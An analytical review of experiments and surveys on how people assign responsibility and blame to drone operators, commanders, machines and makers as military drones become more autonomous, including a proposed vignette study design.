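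The model's ideal operator knows exactly how good the machine is. To see what ordinary people do, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified each item. For half of the students, the heights of the two types overlapped a lot, which made those students poor inspectors. The other half had an easier task. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

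| Student | System | Share predicted for an ideal user | Share measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was badly wrong only in the second row. Students who were much worse than the system should have let it decide nearly everything, but they decided almost half of the outcome themselves. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light, so a larger human share can make decisions worse. Douer and Meyer attribute the students' behavior to overconfidence.

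The students had a fairly good sense of how their own contribution changed. On a seven-point scale, the less accurate students rated it at 4.3 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. But when asked whether "a human remains responsible" for the process when using the accurate system, the same group averaged 4.3. The two ratings come from different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people think that a person can remain responsible for a process while contributing little to it.

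### Whether soldiers follow the machine

Automation bias means following a machine when one's own evidence should have led to a different choice. It can also mean failing to act, as when someone misses a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. In 1988 the crew of this American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

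Many critics of military AI expect automation bias to turn human approval into a formality. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile by checking its wings and tail against a guide. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an identical experiment in nine countries in 2022.

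In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, cadets who received AI advice switched to a wrong answer because of it in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

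Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the aversion, because it seems to include many trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The number of trials they counted is about what one would expect for all easier rounds with AI advice.

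The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a drone crew. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, whereas the operator watching the farmer's road sees "probable bomb" before forming a view. The cadets also made no life-and-death decisions, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss something the AI had failed to flag. They may have done better than the comparison group because of their training, or because chatbots became familiar to nearly everyone in the three years between the surveys.

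*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a military AI system for choosing targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

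These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine more than they trust each other, but they do not show that soldiers examine recommendations from either source closely enough. If participants had approved 90% of strikes recommended by human officers and 80% of those recommended by the AI, that would be algorithm aversion by this test, even though they would still have approved most of the AI's recommendations. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is sound.

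How much an operator relies on a machine probably depends on what other information the operator has. In experiments described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. The cadets could also see the aircraft. An operator who has only a map and a label can depart from the machine's advice only by guessing or by applying a stricter standard to every strike.

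A faster machine can also leave the operator less time for each target. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could produce fifty in a day.

Operators who seem to defer to an AI system are sometimes obeying a superior's rules. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters, described operators who had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If a commander orders operators to approve every target above a certain score, an operator who complies is formally the human in the loop but has almost no influence on the outcome, however carefully they read the screen.

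## Who people say carried out the strike

Military records may show what an operator saw and which button they pressed, but most of the public has to work out who carried out the strike from only a few sentences in a news report.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Readers may mistakenly name an operator who had no part in the strike. In the out-of-the-loop version of the strike on the farmer's truck, nobody was watching, so a reader who concludes that "the drone pilot" killed the family has named someone who did nothing or never existed.

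The opposite error is to say the machine carried out a strike that a human approved. For example, a reader who concludes that "the AI" killed the family in the in-the-loop version overlooks the person who pressed "approve".

| What the operator did | "The operator carried it out" | "The drone carried it out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved the strike | Correct | Error |
| Supervised and did not stop it | Depends on what the operator saw and chose | Depends on what the operator saw and chose |
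| Nothing | Error | Correct, though someone activated the drone |

The right answer for the middle row depends on what the operator saw and did. An operator who sees the children and decides not to press "stop" has at least let the strike happen, and many people would say that the operator and the drone did it together. If the operator was dealing with another alert, "the drone" is the better answer. Survey researchers can't mark either answer wrong unless the story includes these details.

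Even when an operator approves a strike, the software may have chosen the target. For example, the operator may fire the missile after seeing only a dot and the label "probable bomb". Someone who says "the AI picked the truck and the operator fired" has understood the event correctly, but a question that forces them to choose between the AI and the operator would make them look confused, whichever answer they gave.

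### The human who launched the weapon

People who say a human carried out an autonomous strike are not always wrong, because someone sent the weapon out. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) adopts a definition in which the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself "following a human decision to deploy the weapon". The historian of technology David Mindell, quoted in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, calls full autonomy "human action removed in time". His description fits the out-of-the-loop drone well, because a human had set its task earlier in the day.

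The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) develops this idea into an argument about responsibility in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. He accepts that a military robot is a limited kind of agent. It pursues goals, follows rules, and works under people who can stop it or change its software. But it can't understand criticism of its actions or defend them with reasons, as a responsible adult can. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult planned the robbery, is supervising it and would step in if necessary. Similarly, he thinks the officers who set a military robot's goals and the engineers who maintain it are responsible for what it does.

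Nyholm argues that the user of an autonomous weapon is not excused just because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. In his view, someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes. He thinks there might be a real gap in responsibility if a robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere, or if people lost control of one, but he doesn't think current weapons are like this.

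This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle who carried out the strike. The child in the bank was still the one holding the gun. Someone persuaded by Nyholm could say without contradiction that the drone carried out the strike on the truck and that the commander is responsible for it.

His argument also supports naming the commander who deployed the drone, and perhaps the engineers who kept adjusting its software. It gives no reason to name an operator who happened to be on shift and could neither see the truck nor stop the missile. The argument is weaker when supervisors only decide afterwards whether to use the weapon again, because that kind of supervision could not have saved the family.

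*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a paper on how legislatures could oversee such weapons, suggests a stricter test. It treats deployment itself as the act for which a state is responsible. Attribution at this level requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Someone could use this record to check the claim that "a human did it", which may be true without the record but doesn't identify anybody.

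If a survey offers only "a human" and "the drone" as answers, researchers can't tell a sophisticated answer from a mistaken one. A respondent who chooses "a human" for a strike with no human in the loop may be thinking of the commander who sent the drone, or may wrongly imagine a pilot controlling it remotely.

### The Houston thesis

*Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, combines a review of earlier research with a survey. The survey covers how much autonomy people think drones have and how much control humans have, how far people approve of using drones in war, and whom they blame when a strike goes wrong. The abstract summarizes the conclusions without giving the sample size, question wording or percentages, so it indicates the direction of the results but not their strength.

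The thesis concludes that the public still struggles to understand what drones can do at different levels of autonomy. If so, many people who read about an "autonomous drone" will misjudge what its operator did. They might wrongly attribute a strike to the operator because they think every drone has a pilot, or to the drone because they think every drone is a robot. The conclusion doesn't show which mistake is more common.

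It has also become harder to say what a well-informed answer would be. The thesis describes true autonomous weapons as not yet developed or deployed. That was never quite right by the Pentagon's definition, which the Phalanx gun already met in its automatic mode. Drones have since become more autonomous. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline*, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy Russian drones in the air without a human approving each interception. Full autonomy remains rare, and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop, but a survey respondent who says some drones can attack on their own is no longer mistaken.

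Approval depended on how much people knew about the situation. Respondents gave drones considerable support when the question left out the realities of using them. When the question included those realities, they preferred to send a human combatant to avoid collateral damage, even if the drone had high military value. *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which troop protection and the weapons' relative effectiveness strongly influenced attitudes to autonomous weapons. Since protecting troops is a reason to use such a weapon, context presumably doesn't always reduce support.

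The preference for a human combatant is slightly puzzling if respondents knew that an ordinary military drone has a human crew. They may have thought that a soldier on the ground would see more than a crew watching video. Or they may have pictured a drone as replacing human judgement, and so underestimated the crew's part.

When asked about collateral damage, people tended to blame the humans involved, whatever the level of automation or autonomy. The thesis treats its findings as signs of distrust in autonomous weapons and of "incoherent, underdeveloped legal thinking" about accountability.

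That judgement seems too harsh, at least for the result on blame. People could have several reasons for blaming a human every time. They may not have noticed that the level of autonomy changed, which is plausible given how poorly they understood it. They may have noticed and still blamed whoever launched the weapon. Or they may think that a machine can't deserve blame, so they have to blame a human. Only people who failed to notice the change have misunderstood the strike. Nyholm would agree with those who blamed the person who launched the weapon.

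"The human element" is also a broad category. A respondent might blame the operator for a strike that the operator approved, and the commander for a strike that no operator could have stopped. The respondent has shifted blame as control shifted, but a count of how often people blame a human would not show this.

A small survey about autonomous ambulances had a similar problem. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that most of the fire service personnel surveyed named the same party as primarily responsible under both driving conditions. But participants who described responsibility as broader or conditional chose different types of party from one another, and the paper concludes that asking people to pick one party may not fully capture their views. Fire service personnel are not the general public, and a crash differs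 from an attack, so the survey says little about drone strikes beyond that point about method.

### The Russian experiment

*Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025) reports a vignette experiment in Russia. The researchers recruited 1,888 paid volunteers through Yandex.Toloka, an online platform, from 27 to 29 March 2023, about 13 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After they removed those who didn't finish, failed attention checks or took too long, 1,103 people aged 18 to 54 remained, about half of them women.

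Research on public attitudes to drone strikes has concentrated on the United States (Alparone et al., 2025, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*), so data from Russia are useful. Zernova and Rodionova's scenarios were also unusual because they described a conflict between two states with no obvious villain, whereas many earlier experiments described a state attacking terrorists.

They varied three details of each story:

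- The actor was a human, a remotely piloted drone or a drone equipped with AI.
- The mission was one of seven military ones, including an air attack, defence, reconnaissance and peacekeeping, or a non-military one, collecting soil on the Moon.
- The actor belonged either to the respondent's own country or to its opponent.

This makes 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 vignettes, and each person read eight, chosen at random. After each one, they answered four questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The two questions on agency were how free the actor's decision was and how independently the actor behaved. The two on responsibility were how responsible the actor was for what had been done and how well the actor understood the consequences. Zernova and Rodionova averaged the two answers in each pair.

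| Difference in average rating | Agency | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human above remotely piloted drone | 3.97 | 5.98 |
| Human above AI drone | 3.07 | 5.67 |
| AI drone above remotely piloted drone | 0.90 | 0.30 |

People rated AI drones above remotely piloted drones in agency and responsibility, but they rated both kinds far below humans. Adding AI closed about 23% of the gap in agency between a remotely piloted drone and a human (0.90 out of 3.97), but only about 5% of the gap in responsibility (0.30 out of 5.98). Respondents seem to have thought that an AI drone acts somewhat more independently but is not much more responsible for what it does.

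Both differences between the drones were statistically significant, but with more than 8,800 sets of ratings, even small differences can be. Judging from the figures in Zernova and Rodionova's tables, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 for agency and 2.3 for responsibility, after their statistical model accounted for the other factors. Cohen's d for the AI drone compared with the remotely piloted one is therefore roughly 0.38 for agency, a small to medium effect, and 0.13 for responsibility, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. The d for responsibility between a human and a remotely piloted drone is about 2.6, which is very large.

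Some of that difference may come from the question about awareness. Few people think a drone is aware of anything, so this question would lower its responsibility score whatever they thought about fault. If respondents gave humans 10 for awareness and drones 0, that alone would put the averages 5 points apart. But answers to the two questions were strongly correlated (0.88), so humans probably scored much higher on the direct question about responsibility too.

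Some people may also have given the drones low scores because they thought the question made no sense. In *AI in the Sky*, a set of American surveys about a missile strike that would endanger a child, 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI, but only 51% were comfortable doing so about an autonomous drone. Someone who rejects the question may choose 0, which looks the same as a 0 from someone who considered it and decided that the drone bears no responsibility.

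Respondents gave actors about 0.5 points more agency for collecting Moon soil than for a ground attack, and about 0.7 more than for an air attack. Zernova and Rodionova suggest that people see the military as a hierarchy in which nobody acts very freely. Yet responsibility ratings did not vary significantly with the mission, so following orders apparently made actors seem less free but not less responsible.

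Nationality mattered much less. Respondents gave actors on their own side 0.18 points more agency than actors on the opponent's side. Zernova and Rodionova had expected respondents to assign more responsibility to the opponent's side, but responsibility ratings were 0.12 points higher for the respondents' own side. That difference was too uncertain to pass the strict test the researchers had set.

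These results may not describe Russians in general, because the participants were people who do paid tasks online, and the sample excluded everyone over 54. The war was also in the news every day. Each person read eight stories, so most would have seen more than one kind of actor and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. This may have exaggerated the differences.

Earlier research in the Netherlands found a similar pattern for agency. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2020) surveyed 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. Each read about either a human-operated drone or one of two versions of an autonomous weapon. Staff attributed more agency to the plainly described version of the autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, on a scale that covered thought, free will, and setting and achieving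 goals. Verdiesen had expected them to regard it as a tool like any other, with no more agency than the drone.

The Dutch staff nevertheless blamed the actions of the human-operated drone more than those of the autonomous one. They may have been blaming the operator, since the drone's actions were partly the operator's. But the groups may also have differed in more than what they read. The group that read about the plainly described autonomous weapon had 32 more people than the group that read about the human-operated drone, possibly because some people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons quit when they got the other story.

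### The missing pilot

Zernova and Rodionova asked people to rate the drone but not its pilot. The human in their experiment was a different actor in a separate story. Their results therefore can't show that responsibility moves from human to machine as drones become more autonomous.

Suppose people would give a remotely piloted drone 2 points for responsibility and its pilot 8. The AI drone then gets 2.3. The person who sent it might get 7.7, which would suggest that a little responsibility had moved to the machine. But that person might also get 8, as if autonomy made no difference to the human, or 3, as if most of the responsibility had disappeared. The Russian results are compatible with all three possibilities. Zernova and Rodionova suspect that people shift some responsibility to an autonomous drone, but acknowledge that their design cannot establish this.

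Other experiments suggest that this kind of shift is possible. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In one of its studies, blaming one agent more led people to blame the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. Researchers can detect this only by asking about both agents in the same event.

For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin surveyed 430 people in 2007, more than half of whom had experience in robotics research. They asked how responsible various parties would be for a robot's lethal mistake. They asked about each party separately, so respondents could hold several responsible at once. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89% said the soldier would be significantly or very significantly responsible, and 18% said the same of the robot. When the robot was autonomous, 41% said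 the same of the robot.

For the autonomous robot, Moshkina and Arkin removed the soldier from the list of parties that respondents could hold responsible. This was logical because they had defined an autonomous robot as one that no soldier controls, but it also meant that respondents couldn't mistakenly hold an uninvolved soldier responsible. A survey can measure how often people attribute a strike to an operator who had no part in it only if it offers that operator as a possible answer.

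A better test would describe exactly what the operator saw and could do, and check that respondents had understood it. It would then ask who carried out the strike, with the operator, the commander and the drone as separate options, and ask about blame afterwards. People seem able to keep such questions apart. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, respondents gave different average ratings when asked separately about causal and moral responsibility. For blame, at least, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) asked about the operator directly, measuring how much Americans blame a drone's operator at different levels of autonomy.

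## How blame on the operator changes as autonomy rises

Americans blame a drone's operator less for killing civilians when the drone has more autonomy. Zwald and colleagues found this in a representative sample of the US public. Their study is the most direct evidence on the question because they kept asking about the operator as the drone's autonomy rose. Neither Moshkina and Arkin nor the Russian researchers did this.

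### The American experiments

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three survey experiments in which they varied how much autonomy the human and the machine had, up to full autonomy for either. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians.

In the study, trust in reliability, or confidence that a system will work, hardly changed between full human and full machine autonomy. Interpersonal trust is the kind people place in one another, and it usually depends on whether they think the other person means well and will act decently. This trust fell as the machine became more autonomous, and so did blame on the operator.

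The summary of these experiments gives the direction of each effect but not its size. A reported decline in average blame could therefore be a fall from 6.5 to 6.3 on a seven-point scale, with the public still holding the operator almost fully to blame for what an autonomous machine did, or a fall from 6.5 to 3, with the public largely excusing the operator.

Respondents' trust in the system's reliability hardly changed as autonomy rose. If many of them had blamed the operator less because they assumed that an autonomous drone was more accurate, or more likely to malfunction, that trust should have changed too. They were more likely reacting to the operator's smaller role.

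Interpersonal trust fell along with blame, so less blame for the operator does not mean that people are happier with the weapon. If a government automated its drones, the public might blame the operators less but be warier of the whole arrangement.

Kneer and Christen (2023) also conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. Their experiment, about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, included Japanese and German participants as well as Americans, so it offers some support from outside the United States.

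### Two surveys that asked about the drone

Some earlier results seem to point the other way. Verdiesen and colleagues gave the same short story to 239 Dutch defence staff and 294 civilians on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Most of the civilians were probably not Dutch, since the paper describes its samples as coming from northwest Europe and the United States.

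In the story, a drone is protecting a military convoy near Mosul in Iraq when a vehicle approaches at high speed. The drone detects four people with large weapon-shaped objects and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four and also five children who were playing near the road. Each person read one of three versions:

- Human-operated: the story calls the weapon a "Human Operated drone".
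- Neutral agency: the story calls it an "autonomous drone" and gives no further description.
- High agency: the story adds that the autonomous drone considers several options on its own and compares their merits before choosing to attack.

Respondents then rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with nine statements. The one about blame was "The drone is to blame for the action."

| Average agreement that the drone is to blame | Human-operated drone | The two autonomous versions |
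| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch defence staff | 23 | 15 and 18 |
| Civilians | 29 | 49 and 50 |

The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone slightly more than the autonomous ones, while the civilians blamed the autonomous drones much more. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between groups this small. The gaps of 5 and 8 points among the defence staff could therefore be largely due to chance, but the civilians' gap of 20 points almost certainly was not. The paper does not report significance tests for blame. In Verdiesen's thesis, which contains the original analysis of the defence staff, blame did not correlate significantly with how much agency the staff saw in the weapon.

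Neither group rated the operator, and the human-operated version barely mentions one. The researchers deliberately changed as few words as possible, so the "Human Operated drone" scans the area, identifies the driver and attacks, just as the autonomous one does. Readers who blamed the crew for the children's deaths could therefore have ended up at opposite ends of the scale. Some could have agreed with the statement because they treated the drone and its crew as one thing, while others could have disagreed because they thought the fault lay with the crew.

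The story also differs from the American one in a way that may have reduced blame. Zwald and colleagues described a mistake, whereas the drone near Mosul hits its intended targets, who seem to be armed insurgents about to attack a convoy, and the children die as collateral damage. Defence staff in particular may have seen this as a terrible outcome of a defensible decision. Their average agreement that the drone was to blame stayed below 25 in every version.

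Blame also differed from the other ratings, so it did not simply reflect dislike of the weapon. The defence staff trusted the human-operated drone more to act correctly in future (41, against 30 for both autonomous versions), and the autonomous drones made them more anxious, but they did not blame the autonomous drones more. The civilians did blame them more, although their trust was about the same for all three versions, between 40 and 43.

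In an earlier pilot study with 709 respondents and 14 versions of the story, Verdiesen asked about the human operator only in the versions with a human-operated drone. Respondents blamed the operator significantly more than they blamed an autonomous drone with little agency. They also blamed that drone less than autonomous drones that seemed to deliberate. But no version included both an operator and an autonomous drone, so the pilot can't show whether people would have blamed the operator less once the drone was choosing its own targets. In the later study of defence staff, Verdiesen asked only about the drone, to compare how people saw the two machines.

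These surveys therefore do not contradict the American result. The civilians' answers fit it fairly well, since people who put more of the fault on an autonomous drone might put less on its operator, though they need not. The defence staff's answers are too close together and too ambiguous to be strong evidence for or against it.

### How blame can fall while the operator stays first

Respondents in the University of Houston thesis *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones* tended to blame the humans involved whatever the level of autonomy. This finding is harder to reconcile with a decline in blame on the operator, and it may suggest that autonomy makes no difference to blame.

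However, one finding is about whom people blame, and the other is about how much they blame the operator. The invented ratings below, out of 10, are for the same mistaken strike under two arrangements.

| Party | Human-in-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 8 | 5 |
| Machine | 1 | 4 |
| Maker | 3 | 4 |

People who felt this way would name the operator both times if they had to pick one party. A researcher who recorded only that choice would report that autonomy had no effect, even though ratings of the operator's blame had fallen by three points. If individual ratings of the operator had a standard deviation of 2.5, Cohen's d for that fall would be 1.2, a very large effect.

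People's ratings would vary around the average, so some of the change would show up in their choices. Suppose, leaving the maker aside, that the gap between a person's ratings of the operator and the machine follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. With the operator in the loop, the average gap is 7 points, and about 99% of people would rate the operator above the machine. With the operator out of the loop, the average gap is 1 point, and about 63% would. Both groups could fairly be said to have "tended to blame the human", although more than a third of the second group did not.

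A broad category such as "the human element" could hide an even larger fall in blame on the operator. Suppose the out-of-the-loop ratings were 2 for the operator, 4 for the machine and 5 for the maker. The operator would now be the least blamed of the three, but people choosing between "a human" and "the machine" could still choose the human because they were thinking of the maker.

The Houston result is therefore compatible with almost any decline in blame on the operator. It would conflict with the American experiments only if the Houston respondents had rated the operator separately and their ratings had stayed level. The invented numbers show only that both findings can be true, and a real survey might produce quite different numbers.

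The direction of the change doesn't show whether people blame the operator fairly. If blame falls from 8 to 5, the lower rating might well be fair for an operator who launched the weapon knowing its faults. But an operator who happened to be on shift, and could neither see the target nor stop the missile, deserves something close to 0. For that person, the fall is in the right direction, but a 5 is still much too high.

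### Approving a strike and supervising one

The invented ratings and most of the evidence leave out the supervising operator. If average blame is 8 when the operator approves the strike and 5 when the operator takes no part, blame on an operator who supervises and fails to stop the strike could fall anywhere between those ratings or outside that range.

| In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop | What it would suggest |
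| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | People treat a failure to stop the strike like an approval |
| 8 | 6.5 | 5 | People see supervision as a halfway stage |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | People treat a supervisor like someone who took no part |

A survey that compared only the two extremes would find the same three-point fall in every row. Zwald and colleagues describe their findings for full human autonomy and full machine autonomy, and report a decline as the machine's autonomy increases. That description does not show how much blame a supervisor with a veto would get. Verdiesen and colleagues compared a human-operated drone with autonomous ones. They define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack no human can stop after launch, but they did not tell respondents whether anyone could have stopped the attack in the story.

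Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) compared approval with supervision in *Capable but Amoral?*, but they asked people to judge themselves. In the study, 428 people recruited online played drone operators in a computer simulation. In one scenario, a terrorist drone carrying a bomb was heading for a full football stadium, and the participant chose where to shoot it down, knowing roughly how many people might die at each place. In the other, the participant chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory.

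Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. Half worked in the loop, where the expert or AI gave advice and the participant decided. The rest worked on the loop, where the expert or AI decided and the participant could veto. Participants had 30 seconds per decision. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how morally responsible they held themselves and the expert or AI.

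The arrangement did not significantly affect how responsible participants held themselves or the AI. It had a detectable effect only on ratings of the AI's programmer, where the two averages were 3.69 and 3.70. Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected a larger difference because earlier research in social psychology suggested that people hold someone more responsible for doing something than for letting it happen.

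For these participants, equal ratings were arguably correct. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator has the same share of the outcome with a veto as with a right of approval, if the operator has the same information and always responds in time. The participants had the same map, figures and 30 seconds in both arrangements. They also departed from the AI's choice in between 38% and 55% of cases, depending on the decision, and a veto used that often gives people as much influence as a right of approval.

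There are several reasons not to assume that the public would judge a real supervisor in the same way:

- The instructions told every participant that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, whichever arrangement they worked under. That alone may have evened out the ratings.
- Tolmeijer and colleagues left out 47 people who failed to decide in time. Silence is exactly where the two arrangements come apart.
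- The experts and the AI never gave clearly bad advice, so nobody had to judge an operator who had let an obvious mistake through.
- With about 214 people in each arrangement, the experiment had only a little better than an even chance of detecting a small difference (a d of 0.2).

People may also judge themselves by different standards than they apply to a stranger in the news. A participant who vetoed half of the AI's choices remembers doing so, but a newspaper reader learns only that someone was "supervising".

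The best reading of the evidence is that people blame the operator less when the machine is fully autonomous than when a human has full control. Blame may not fall evenly between those two points, so it is unclear how much of it a supervising operator receives. This gap is awkward because the facts are also least clear when a human supervises the machine.

### A test of all three arrangements

A vignette experiment could settle most of this at moderate cost, using the strike on the farmer's truck with the same wrong label, missile and deaths in every version. Three versions would not be enough, because readers told only that one operator approved the strike and another supervised it might imagine that the first had studied the video and the second was distracted. The story has to state what each operator could see.

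| Arrangement | What the operator could see | What the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Live video, with the children visible for 30 seconds | Missed the children and approved the strike |
| In the loop | A dot on a map and the label "probable vehicle bomb" | Approved the strike |
| On the loop | Live video, with the children visible for 30 seconds | Missed the children and did not press "stop" |
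| On the loop | A dot on a map and the label "probable vehicle bomb" | Did not press "stop" |
| Out of the loop | Nothing | Was on shift, but could not stop the strike |

The out-of-the-loop version includes an idle operator so that respondents can blame the wrong person. All five versions should describe what happened without using the word "autonomous".

If people judge by what the operator could see and do, they should blame the two operators with live video about equally, those with only a label somewhat less, and the one who could do nothing hardly at all. If they judge mainly by who pressed a button, they should blame both operators in the loop more than both on the loop, whatever was on the screen. If they simply want a human held responsible for the deaths, they will still give the operator who could do nothing a high blame rating.

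Respondents should then rate the operator, the commander, the machine and the maker separately, from 0 to 10 and in random order. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) offers a good model. In that study, 786 Americans read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The second driver sometimes killed a pedestrian by intervening wrongly and sometimes missed the chance to intervene. Respondents rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale and, separately, how far each had caused the death. This design can show whether people blame a human monitor differently from a machine with the same job.

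The questionnaire should also ask what respondents think the operator could have done. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had overseen a drone that crashed separately rated their own responsibility, the system's and the developer's. Other items included "I could have prevented the drone from crashing" and "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". With "the operator" in place of "I", these items would help to separate two groups who give the operator a high score: those who wrongly think the operator could have stopped the missile, and those who know the operator could not but blame the operator anyway. A clearer news report might change the first group's minds but probably not the second's.

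A comprehension check would be a stricter way to do this, because it would ask factual questions, such as whether the strike needed the operator's approval. Many people would fail it. Tolmeijer and colleagues turned away 141 people, more than a fifth of those who reached the question, because they could not correctly answer how their own controls worked, even though they had just completed a training mission.

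Researchers usually discard respondents who fail a comprehension check, but in a study of public misunderstanding they are part of the result. Discarding them can also bias the comparison between groups. If supervision is harder to understand than approval, more people will fail in the on-the-loop groups, and those who remain will be more careful readers than those in the other groups. It would be better to report the results for everyone first and then for those who passed. The check should come after the blame ratings, since asking whether the operator could have stopped the missile would draw attention to that possibility.

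At the end, the same respondents should pick the one party most to blame. The invented ratings show only that most respondents could pick the operator in every version even as their ratings of the operator's blame fell. If real respondents answered this way, that would confirm that the pattern occurs.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two versions, the researchers would need about 390 people per version, or nearly 2,000 for all five. Detecting a d of 0.4 would take only about 100 per version. The larger sample is worth recruiting because the interesting result may be that people treat two arrangements alike, and a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. The researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps half a point out of 10. Each person should read only one version, since anyone who saw both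 the "approve" and the "stop" button would probably guess what the study was about.

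## Where the rest of the blame goes: the machine, the commander and the maker

When people blame the operator less, they may blame the machine, the commander or the maker more, or they may assign less blame overall. The fall in operator blame that Zwald and colleagues found is compatible with any of these, but other experiments measured how much people blamed several parties for the same deaths.

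### An AI pilot and its commander

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen asked people about a pilot who commits a war crime. They recruited 398 people through paid online platforms in the United States, Japan and Germany. They removed anyone who failed an attention check, was not a native speaker of the survey's language, or finished the story and the first question in under 15 seconds. That left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

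In the story, two countries are at war, and General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. Each participant read about one of two pilots, chosen at random: Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The story closely follows a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible for what such a machine does.

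Participants rated five things on a scale from 1 to 7: how wrong the bombing was, how causally and morally responsible the pilot was for the deaths, and then how causally and morally responsible the general was. They thought the bombing was about equally wrong whichever pilot carried it out, but they assigned moral responsibility differently depending on the pilot. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d. The overall figures come from the 2023 draft of the paper.

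| Participants | How far the AI pilot fell below the human pilot | How much higher the commander scored for sending the AI | Difference in the average for pilot and commander together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

All the differences in the two middle columns were statistically significant, and none in the last column were. The overall d of 0.89 means that, about 74% of the time, a random participant who read about Woods would hold the pilot more responsible than a random participant who read about EMEX2 would.

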